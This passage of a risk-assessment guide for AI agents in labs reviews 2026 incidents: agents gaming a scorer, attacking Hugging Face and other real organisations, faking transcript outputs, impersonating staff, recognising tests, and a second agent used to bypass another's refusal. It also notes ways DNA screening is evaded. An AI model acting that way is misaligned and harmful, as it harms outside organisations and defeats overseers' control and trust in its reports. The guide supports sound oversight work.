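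The figures of 15 minutes and 2.5 hours come from a real incident. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent that should have been offline reached a public chatbot during training. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about 2.5 hours later. At AutoDNA's pace of roughly one step a minute, a robot would have carried out about 150 more steps between the alarm and the stop.

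Only the last two rows strictly describe a loss of control. The solvent order is a near miss, but it still belongs in the assessment because the same order placed on a Friday night might ship before anyone reads the log. The assessor should therefore measure the first two durations when the fewest people are in the laboratory.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest public incident began when OpenAI gave agents a hacking test that accidentally included some impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research, describes what followed between July 8 and 13. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began using a shared message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700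 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on its servers.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised that breaking into another company's servers was outside their task. They joined the attack mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers, and much of their later work, including the attack, was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

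Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, about two days after the attack began. The agents' operator had not stopped the attack. Parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure remained compromised after that date.

The agents also tampered with the record of what they did. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, the output shown for some command was fake. The fakes investigators found were small trials, and Greenblatt (2026) adds in a short summary of the investigation that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the scoring program. That distinction is not very reassuring for an assessor, because laboratory staff would be reading the same logs.

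The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they did much of the analysis with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The totals are probably sound, but the finer percentages could easily be off.

Later in July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations during a hacking test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, and the actions occurred in 10 of them. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting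 it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it.

The breach went unnoticed for three days, until a security alert on July 28. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

Anthropic's agents went unnoticed for much longer. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reread the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups them into three incidents, each with a different model:

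- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

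In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says it is hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. Laboratories will have the same difficulty, since they buy agents largely for their persistence.

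The most recent incident took place on October 20. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of reporting by BleepingComputer, describes an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. The company asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them never to give up. About 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the real problem set, looking for administrators' credentials. Some agents posed as Epoch staff. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

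### No public case from a laboratory

As of mid-November 2026, there is no public report of an agent in a scientific laboratory running an unapproved experiment, buying materials outside its scope, or skipping a safety test on its own initiative. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also finds no public evidence that an agent has started a biological-weapons project, obtained biological materials, or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous pathogen.

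Ynet's *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר*, an Israeli news article based on a report in Wired, describes the nearest case. The biotechnology company Exin Therapeutics had an agent choose one of 19 gene therapies for a mouse with epilepsy, decide where in the brain to inject it, and control the needle. Claude Opus 5.5 planned the experiment but refused to do the injection, citing the danger to the mouse if something interrupted the injection. The researchers switched to Claude Sonnet 5, which agreed to do it.

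A fault in the robot's coordinates put the target out of the needle's reach. The Sonnet agent noticed the problem but would not change the control code, because it had been instructed not to. The researchers had another agent change the code without telling it that a live animal was on the table. The mouse survived. The company has not yet published the results in a peer-reviewed journal.

People made each of these decisions, so nobody lost control here. The Sonnet agent provides limited evidence that a clear prohibition can work, but the prohibition stopped working once somebody asked a different agent. In a team that runs unattended, a planner could make the same request, and it would look like an ordinary coding job to the agent that received it. An assessor should therefore check that each limit applies to the whole team.

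The lack of other laboratory cases is only mildly reassuring. Few laboratories give agents this much freedom, and those that do may not be looking for breaches. A laboratory that has never searched its logs for unapproved actions may have had some without knowing it. Anthropic found its incidents only after another company's disclosure prompted it to search old records. Turner notes that the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks has questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight.

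### Whether hacking tests predict laboratory behaviour

The danger in a laboratory is probably smaller than the hacking incidents suggest. The agents in those tests had been instructed to break into something, so breaking into the wrong target was only a small departure from their task. They had internet access, whether or not this was intended, and many of the usual safeguards were off. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic says much the same about its own incidents. An agent controlling a pipetting robot also has far fewer ways to cause harm than one with internet access, and the robot works slowly.

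AISI did not instruct its agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution. A laboratory can avoid both mistakes, but AISI also saw breaches when the agent had everything it needed.

The incidents should be taken seriously because they were usually set off by a blocked task and a strong push to complete it, a combination that is normal in science. Most candidate drugs don't work, so an agent told to find one that reduces scarring may have a task as impossible as the broken ones in OpenAI's test. It could still appear to succeed by skipping the toxicity test or dropping the wells that spoil the result. Tomašev and colleagues warn that autonomous agents are particularly good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them earn the reward without achieving the real objective. Agents could exploit a badly chosen laboratory measurement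 in the same way.

Not all the evidence came from hacking tests. The agents that probed Epoch's website were working on a mathematics request, and OpenAI intended GPT-6.1 Astra for general work in ChatGPT and its coding product. The companies' assurances about safeguards also cover less than they seem to, because there is no obvious reason why a filter that blocks hacking would also catch an agent leaving out an assay.

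Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which evaluates models' biological abilities, tells The Irish Times that a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect, but that detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. In the same article, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety expects either another disruption on the scale of Hugging Face or a biological-weapons incident within a year. David Relman of Stanford says scientists have not agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology.

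The incidents are fairly strong evidence that an agent in a laboratory might break a rule when its task is blocked, but very poor evidence of how often it would. The rates from AISI (10 runs in 122) and Anthropic (six in 141,006) differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. The lung team should not use either to estimate its own system's rate, and has to test that system instead.

### What a clean test shows

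Suppose the lung team gives its agents 300 tasks and finds no breach. Let p be the true chance of a breach in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

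p ≈ 3/n

If a team finds no breaches in n runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the breach rate is about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 runs and 0.1% for 3,000. If it finds one breach, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

A team whose tests put the breach rate below 1% per task could still have about ten breaches a year if it runs 1,000 tasks. To be 95% confident that the chance of any breach in those 1,000 tasks is below 5%, it would need about 58,000 test runs without a breach. That many runs is impractical on a laboratory robot, so tests alone can't justify giving an agent access to anything where a single breach would be unacceptable.

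AISI's figures show how weak the bound is when there are few runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined, which gives a bound of about 7% for the five as a group. If each had about nine runs, the bound for any one of them is about 28% (3/n slightly overstates it at such small numbers), so a model with no breaches could be just as prone to them as Mythos 5.

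The formula also depends on several assumptions, and the incidents of 2026 cast doubt on all of them.

A clean result from a loss-of-control test can't be relied on once the model changes, because the test assumes that the tested system is the one in use. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope, and the system card describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1, because it did badly at staying within scope.

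The test tasks must also resemble the real ones. Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorized attacks in a simulation. This can be consistent with OpenAI's finding, because a model can behave better on everyday work and worse under pressure. Many of the lung team's 300 tasks should have no good answer, for example because all thirty drugs in a set fail, and should include a tempting shortcut that does no harm if an agent takes it.

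Agents' behavior may not be independent if they share anything. One of AISI's agents left public offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents was closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. If the lung team's agents keep a shared memory between runs, the team should wipe it before each run or count the whole series as one run.

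The bound also holds only if reviewers notice every breach. If they catch only a fraction d of breaches, the bound becomes 3/(d × n), so it doubles if they miss half.

### When a model recognises the test

The remaining assumption is that the agent behaves the same in tests as in real work. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes GPT-6 Astra as "remarkably aware of being evaluated", which raises the concern that it behaves well in tests to pass them.

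In the worst case, the model recognises a fraction r of the n test runs and always behaves well in those. Only the other runs then provide evidence, so the bound rises to 3/((1 − r) × n). If the lung team's model recognises 80% of its 300 test runs, and the reviewers catch half of the breaches in the rest, the bound is 3/(0.2 × 0.5 × 300), or 10% instead of 1%. If the model recognises every test run, clean runs provide no evidence about its behaviour in real work, however many there are.

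Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the setting was a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better, but three incidents under different conditions can't establish a trend. In a laboratory, an agent that mistakes a real robot for a simulated one might treat a dangerous mixture as harmless.

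More realistic tests help, but agents may still recognise them. When Trajectory Labs moved its experiment to a copy of Epoch's website, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real site. The lung team could build its tests from old requests, run them through the same robot software as real work, and mix them into an ordinary week's work. It should then search the logs of real work for the same kinds of breach. A higher breach rate in real work than in the tests would suggest that the agents can distinguish tests from real work, or that the test tasks were too easy.

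A model can behave well throughout testing and differently afterwards, even if it never recognises that it is being tested. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how training can give a model a goal that differs from the intended one but produces the same behaviour in every situation its developers tried. The lung team's agents might have learned to produce plates that the scientist approves, which looks the same as producing sound plates until the scientist stops checking.

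### A design without agents

Bengio and colleagues doubt that tests and training will make highly capable agents safe, and instead propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. A world model would generate theories that account for the data, and a second component would answer questions by working out how probable each answer is, given those theories. Neither component would have a goal to pursue in the world, so neither would have a reason to look for a way around a blocked task.

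Such a system could still help to choose experiments. Suppose two theories of how a drug reduces scarring are equally likely. In one experiment, the first theory gives a 90% chance that the level of a certain protein falls, and the second gives 10%. If the level falls, the probability of the first theory rises from 50% to 90%. In another experiment, both theories give a 60% chance of a fall, so the result would not favor either theory. A simple program can use these predictions to pick the more informative experiment. Adam, the yeast robot, did something similar within a very narrow field.

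Under the proposal, the system could also help researchers build more powerful AI safely and act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

Prediction can become a way of influencing events, as when a forecast changes an election. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose that the system answer as if it didn't exist or couldn't affect the world, and that its training objective be fixed and independent of real-world interactions. They argue that more computing power would make the system safer, since the objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it.

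The most obvious objection to the Scientist AI is that science requires action. Tomašev and colleagues point out that past data can reveal correlations, but finding causes takes physical experiments. Once a laboratory connects the Scientist AI to a robot and feeds the results back, the combined system comes close to being an agent. It would still be safer than the lung team's system, because fixed software that can only fill plates cannot order a solvent.

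Even if the guardrail allows only low-risk actions, the risk can add up over a long run. AutoDNA's earlier storage run took 9,365 steps. If each step had just under a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one harm would be about 61%. The guardrail would therefore have to assess whole plans as well as single steps. A much stricter limit would require reliable estimates of very small probabilities, which are hardest to get for the new mixtures that a laboratory most wants to try.

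A system that only answers questions also does little to prevent misuse, because a person can act on an honest answer about toxins. Such a system is still only a research plan. The argument that more computation makes it safer depends on the system getting close to the ideal solution, and nobody has shown that a real one would. Developers competing to sell agents that complete tasks may not wait for that evidence.

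An assessor can apply the principle without waiting for the invention, by asking whether each job in the lung team needs an agent. The hypothesis agent could answer questions without tools, and a fixed script could turn an approved layout into robot commands. Only the planner and the literature agents would then be free to choose their own next step, and neither needs access to the robot or the purchasing account.

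## Choosing safeguards and monitoring

Denying the lung team's planner access to the robot and the purchasing account is a sensible first safeguard because it has almost no drawbacks. Most other safeguards require money, take time or limit scientific freedom, and each reduces only some of the harms.

### Matching safeguards to harms

| Safeguard | Harm it reduces | What it costs | What it leaves |
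|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Unapproved purchases, data leaks, intrusion into outside computers | People have to do some steps themselves | Misuse of the remaining permissions |
| Human authorisation of high-risk experiments | Dangerous or irreversible experiments | Staff time and delay | Whatever a tired or misled reviewer approves |
| Vetted access for users | Misuse by strangers | Paperwork, and some honest users shut out | Insiders and stolen accounts |
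| Screening of DNA and chemical orders | Purchase of known dangerous materials | Delay and false alarms | Disguised orders, and materials already in the building |
| Physical interlocks | Injury, fire, broken equipment | Installation, and less flexible equipment | Anything harmful within the physical limits |
| Rehearsal in a simulated laboratory | Collisions, impossible commands, missing steps | Building the simulator and keeping it current | Chemistry and faults that the simulator omits |
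| Records of who authorised what | Repeated errors, disputes about responsibility | Storage, and time to read them | The first occurrence of any harm |
| Power to suspend the system | Harm that grows while the system runs | Spoiled experiments | Damage done before the stop |

A severe harm needs at least two safeguards that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Permissions, the approval queue and the logs are often all part of the harness, so one fault there could disable all three. For the lung team's purchases, a spending limit set by the university's finance office would still work if the harness failed.

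Other organisations operate some safeguards. Chan and colleagues assign laboratories responsibility for human authorisation at safety-critical stages and for logs that nobody can alter, and DNA suppliers responsibility for checking customers and comparing related orders. An assessment that relies on a supplier's checks should name the supplier and give evidence that the checks work.

### Limits in software and hardware

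Permissions should separate the agents that read from the agents that act. Chan and colleagues warn that instructions embedded in a paper, a database or a tool's output can redirect an agent or trigger unauthorised use of a tool. The lung team's literature agents read from the open internet, so they shouldn't be able to send email or place orders. They could still pass a planted instruction to an agent that can, but the harness can make this harder by accepting only a few fixed fields from them, such as a drug's name, a dose and the source.

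A physical interlock prevents an action even if the software commands it. A switch on the robot's door can cut power to the arm when a technician reaches in, and a thermal cut-out can turn off a heater at a set temperature. These devices are especially valuable because they don't depend on anyone correctly predicting what an agent will do. But they also interfere with work, and staff who are late with an experiment may tape the door switch down, so the assessor should check whether any interlocks have been bypassed.

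A simulated rehearsal runs the robot's program on a software model of the laboratory before the robot runs it. This can reveal that an arm would hit a lid or that a well would stay empty, but it won't reveal that two liquids give off a toxic gas unless somebody has put that reaction into the simulator. A second rehearsal on the real robot with dyed water would catch some of the mechanical faults that the simulator misses. The laboratory should then run exactly the program it rehearsed, because if an agent changes the program afterwards, even to improve it, the rehearsal results no longer apply.

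### Why human approval weakens

Human authorisation, which can look like the strongest safeguard, weakens quickly as the number of requests grows. Suppose the lung team's agents send one scientist 400 requests a day and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take 13 hours and 20 minutes. A scientist who can spare two hours has 18 seconds per request, enough to read the drug's name but not to check the dose against the stock concentration.

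Even a scientist with enough time may have little incentive to read each request carefully. If two of the 400 requests are dangerous, a scientist who approves everything unread is still right 99.5% of the time, and every uneventful day makes careful reading seem less worthwhile. A refusal leaves the robot idle immediately, while a wrong approval may do no visible harm for months. Because the agent usually writes the summary that the scientist reads, the approval screen should show the actual command, with the substance, amount and destination, beside the agent's description.

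Seven people with two hours each could review the 400 requests, but each would see only a seventh of them, which would make it harder to recognise a harmful project split into innocent-looking steps.

The team therefore has to decide which requests a person should review. The table compares three ways to handle the same 400 requests, using invented review times.

| What a person approves | Time per day | Main weakness |
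|---|---|---|
| Every step | 400 requests × 2 minutes = 13 hours 20 minutes | The reviewer stops reading |
| Batches | 20 plates × 10 minutes = 3 hours 20 minutes | One bad well is easy to miss on a normal-looking plate |
| Exceptions | 12 unusual requests × 10 minutes, plus 20 random routine ones × 2 minutes = 2 hours 40 minutes | The rules may treat a dangerous request as routine |

Batch approval suits experiments that the agents plan together, and it lets the reviewer see how the steps fit. The approval should apply to one exact version of the plan and lapse if an agent changes a dose.

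Approval by exception depends on the rules that sort the requests. Fixed limits, such as a list of drugs and a maximum dose, are safer for sorting than another language model. The random sample is meant to find gaps in the rules, but it works slowly. If one dangerous request a day passes as routine among the other 387, daily samples of 20 have about a 5% chance of including it on any given day and about a 52% chance of including at least one within two weeks.

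The lung team would probably do best to have a person approve each new set of limits as a batch, let routine plates run within them, and review individually anything hard to undo, such as using the last of a donor's cells or sending a drug to a partner. If nobody answers a request, the harness should refuse it. The laboratory can also test the reviewer by adding a few requests that ought to be refused, with the harness set to block them whatever the reviewer decides. A reviewer who approves them needs fewer requests or more time.

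### DNA and chemical orders

In the United States, screening of DNA orders is changing from a voluntary practice to a condition of federal funding. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the voluntary version from the viewpoint of a company that sells synthetic DNA. The supplier compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Suppliers that skip these checks save money and may win the order.

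The White House issued a stricter policy on November 5, 2026, which the non-profit security organisation NTI describes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so a purchasing agent that picks an uncertified supplier could put other groups'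 grants at risk.

The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Some suppliers may screen orders anyway, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to, and wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier. Rules vary outside the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. A laboratory abroad should check its national rules and ask its supplier in writing what it screens.

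Even compulsory screening leaves gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who worries that someone could order pieces shorter than the 50-letter minimum from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes in the same report that the policy does not cover benchtop synthesizers already in use. If the lung team's building has an older synthesizer, the agents should have no connection to it.

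AI can also disguise a dangerous sequence. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned proteins got past screening software in computer tests. The researchers didn't show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies released fixes before the study appeared. Screening by similarity to known threats will probably need repeated fixes.

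A newer algorithm called GED checks orders split into pieces by examining the whole order and estimating how hard it would be to assemble the pieces into a known toxin sequence, according to Tin Tức's Vietnamese news report *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*. In its developers' own test set, it caught every disguised sequence without false alarms. Real orders are likely to be messier, and a tool that examines one order can't detect pieces bought elsewhere. Chan and colleagues suggest that suppliers share information to close that gap.

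An agent may try to get around a DNA supplier's refusal by ordering from another supplier. The harness should therefore freeze all DNA orders after a refusal until the biosafety officer has reviewed it.

The new US policy covers only DNA and RNA, so a laboratory needs a separate check for chemicals. The simplest is a list of approved substances with a maximum quantity for each. The purchasing system should identify substances by registry number, since one chemical can have a dozen names, and should add up quantities across orders and agents. A list of known dangerous chemicals is a weaker check for a team that designs new molecules, because a new toxic molecule won't be on it. For such a team, a chemist should approve each synthesis.

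### Vetted access

Vetting controls who can use a capability. Chan and colleagues describe a range of access to AI models, from models that anyone can download, to access for approved researchers, to services that run only on the developer's computers. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it can no longer monitor users or withdraw access. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of leading biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Developers can no longer vet who uses those tools, but a laboratory can still decide who uses its robot and materials.

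No binding regime currently verifies who has access to capable biological models, according to Chan and colleagues, so vetted access depends mostly on developers' own programmes. The UK AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026 with a £100 million government commitment, will receive such access. According to the announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and will give the lab trusted access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, along with trusted access and technical support.

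The new organisation will be an independent non-profit and will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that details of its remit and operations have yet to emerge. A British university shouldn't count on it to vet users or approve experiments. The companies' contribution consists largely of credits for their own products, so the lab will need some independence from them to judge those products' risks.

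A university can do its own vetting on a smaller scale. Each user of the lung team's system should have a personal account with an expiry date, tied to a named project and proof of relevant training. Vetting does little to prevent misuse by a trusted colleague, so the few most dangerous actions should require approval from two people, each of whom decides before seeing the other's answer.

### The burden on legitimate and poorer laboratories

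The burden of these safeguards falls mainly on people who mean no harm. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that overreaching regulation could slow American biomedical research, but also that weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse. Gammack acknowledges that screening costs money and delays some orders, and Esvelt expects the new policy to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers. A rich university can hire another officer, but a small laboratory in a poor country may have none. If its suppliers adopt American rules, the laboratory may also have to meet conditions that its government had no part in writing.

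One reply is that laboratories can share a service for safety checks. Hindustan Times argues that India could maintain screening affordably for its own laboratories and others across the Global South, as it has done with digital identity and payments. This answers the objection about cost reasonably well, if somebody pays to set the service up. It would help less with vetting competent scientists whose institutions are unknown to the reviewers.

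Vetting can also give honest users more freedom. Refusals of harmless requests, like those in RAND's tests, affect every customer equally. A developer that knows who its users are can relax such refusals for a vaccine laboratory without relaxing them for everyone. Poorer laboratories benefit only if they can pass the vetting, so whoever runs it should publish the criteria, decide by a deadline, hear appeals and let an established institution vouch for a newcomer. Restrictions should also be proportionate to the danger, so that a team that varies salt concentrations doesn't have to complete the forms required of a team that works with viruses.

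### What to record

Monitoring shows whether the safeguards work after launch. For each approval, the lung team should record who gave it, when, for which version of the plan, what the screen showed and how long the person looked at it. It should also keep the agents' instructions and messages, their tool calls, the robot's own log and every blocked action. Agents have faked command outputs in transcripts, so the team should store these records on a system the agents can't write to.

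Chan and colleagues observe that logs are only as useful as the processes for examining them. Someone therefore needs a fixed hour each week to read a sample of the logs, compare the agents' reports with the robot's log, and count the stock. The same person can track whether the system is delivering the promised benefits, because a risk that seemed acceptable in exchange for thirty good drug candidates may not be acceptable if the system produces none.

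### When to stop

The laboratory should set its thresholds for stopping before launch, while nobody has a half-finished experiment to protect. These might suit the lung team.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| An agent acts outside its authorized scope and reaches equipment, personal data or anyone outside | Suspend all agents at once |
| A supplier or screener flags an order | Freeze purchasing and call the biosafety officer |
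| Control wells give wrong readings on two plates in a row | Stop the robot and check both plates by hand |
| Part of the log is missing or contradicts the robot's record | Suspend all agents until someone explains it |
| The typical approval takes under 20 seconds for a week | Halve the number of requests the agents may send |

The reason to stop after a single breach is that waiting for statistical proof would take too long. If the assessment assumed a breach rate of 1% per task and was right, three or more breaches would still occur in the first 100 tasks about 8% of the time. A laboratory that used the usual 5% significance level would therefore have to wait for a fourth breach before rejecting the assumed rate.

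Anyone in the room should be able to stop the system, but only the person who controls the agents' credentials should be able to restart it. A stop can ruin a week of work, and a technician who expects to be blamed will hesitate, so the laboratory should promise in writing not to punish a mistaken stop. It should also practise stopping the system twice a year, at least once at night, and time how long the robot takes to halt.

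### After an incident

The first calls go to whoever can limit the damage, usually the person with the credentials and the biosafety officer, and then to the principal investigator and the manager of the donors' data. In the United States, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* reports that the July policy requires institutions with federal life-science funding to designate a responsible official. That official should hear the same day. If the work may meet the policy's definition of dangerous research, the 24-hour deadline for telling the funder applies.

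People outside the institution may need to know just as urgently. If an agent broke into another organisation's computer, the laboratory has to tell that organisation, which may have seen no sign of the break-in. The model's developer and the harness vendor need the logs, since other customers may have the same fault. If the agents leaked donors' data, the laboratory should tell the donors, through the tissue bank if they are anonymous. Under the new US policy, verified screeners will report flagged DNA orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If a purchasing agent places such an order, the investigator could first learn of it from those authorities, unless the harness sends an alert sooner.

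The report should record when the incident began, when someone noticed it, when the system stopped and which safeguard failed. Near misses call for a shorter version of the same report, because a reviewer who happens to catch one dangerous order at 17 seconds may miss the next.

### Changes that require reassessment

Teams should reopen the assessment when they give the system a new model, a new tool or more autonomy, or when they lose a safeguard the assessment relied on. The lung team, for example, should reassess if its DNA supplier loses certification, its biosafety officer leaves without a replacement, or someone disables an interlock to fit a larger instrument. It should also reassess if the agents start working with a new organism or a new group of users, or if another laboratory reports an incident with the same model.

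Every approval should also expire, perhaps after a year, so that a new review can catch small changes that never triggered one. After a suspension, the team should restart the system with fewer permissions and have a person approve each plate. The team can return to approval by exception once the repaired safeguard has passed the test that would have exposed the original fault.

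## Weighing benefits against risks: a worked example

After choosing its safeguards, an institution still has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Reid and colleagues treat this decision as separate from finding and measuring risks, and leave it to each organisation because it depends so much on circumstances. An invented case, simpler than the lung team's, shows how the numbers combine.

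A university wants five agents to improve a harmless enzyme that removes starch stains from clothes. In a cloud laboratory, the agents would test 40 variants of the enzyme in 2,000 batches, each a single small reaction under one set of conditions. If a variant is much better than the original, a detergent company will pay for the right to use it. Every figure about this project is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

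| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Chance of success without the agents | 15% |
| Chance of success with the agents | 30% |
| Gain from success | $2 million |
| Cost of using the agents, including $30,000 for ordinary harms | $120,000 |
| Variants that truly work | 4 of 40 |
| Chance that the test detects a variant that works | 90% |
| Chance that the test passes a variant that doesn't | 10% |
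| Cost of each false finding | $50,000 |
| Breaches of authorized scope in 300 test runs | 0 |
| Share of breaches that human approval catches | 90% |
| Cost of each uncaught breach | $6,000 |
| Cost of a catastrophe | $10 trillion |

### Gains, false findings and breaches

The agents raise the chance of success by 15 percentage points, which is worth 0.15 × $2 million = $300,000 on average. Subtracting the $120,000 cost leaves $180,000.

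In about 85 out of 100 such projects, the agents would make no difference and the university would lose its $120,000. In the other 15, it would be $1.88 million better off. A large university can afford to take this risk many times, but a small institute that would have to dismiss a technician after one failure might reasonably refuse.

The rise from 15% to 30% is the least reliable number. The OpenAI and Ginkgo campaign showed that agents can improve a recipe, but not how much an ordinary program would have improved it. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* explains that the benefits of research are generally harder to estimate than the risk of a laboratory accident, because analysts can list the steps that lead to an accident and look for data on each one.

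In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) therefore give each quantity a most likely value and a range, then use a computer to combine randomly drawn values many times. The university can do a crude version by hand. If the rise could be 5, 15 or 25 points and the gain $1 million, $2 million or $3 million, the nine combinations range from a loss of $70,000 to a profit of $630,000. Two of them lose money, both with the smallest rise. If all nine are equally likely, the average is still a profit of $180,000.

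Half of the apparent successes are false, even though the test is 90% accurate. On average, it detects 3.6 of the 4 variants that work, but it also passes 10% of the 36 that don't, which is another 3.6. If an independent laboratory repeats the test on all of the apparent successes, an average of 3.24 true and 0.36 false findings remain, so 90% are real.

If half of the false findings came from a contaminated enzyme stock that both laboratories used, those 1.8 findings would pass again, along with 0.18 of the other 1.8. Of the confirmed findings, 38% would then be false.

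The agents stayed within their authorized scope in all 300 test runs. By the 3/n rule, their true breach rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 20 breaches in 2,000 batches. If a scientist must approve each batch and catches 90% of the breaches, 2 would get through. The 1% rate is a pessimistic figure rather than a forecast, but at that rate the chance of at least one uncaught breach would be about 86%.

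The $120,000 already includes these harms: 0.36 × $50,000 = $18,000 for false findings and 2 × $6,000 = $12,000 for breaches. Without the repeat, false findings would cost $180,000. Without approval, breaches would cost $120,000. The project would still have a net benefit if the university dropped either safeguard, but it would lose $90,000 if the university dropped both. These results don't count the money saved by dropping the safeguards.

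### The chance of a catastrophe

Suppose the project could lead to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, equivalent to a million deaths valued at $10 million each. Dividing the $180,000 benefit by $10 trillion gives 0.000000018. If the agents add more than 1.8 in 100 million to the chance of such a catastrophe, the expected loss outweighs the benefit.

No test can show that the chance is lower than this, because by the 3/n rule it would take about 167 million similar projects without a catastrophe.

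Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a calculation can't easily settle the question either. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its own argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

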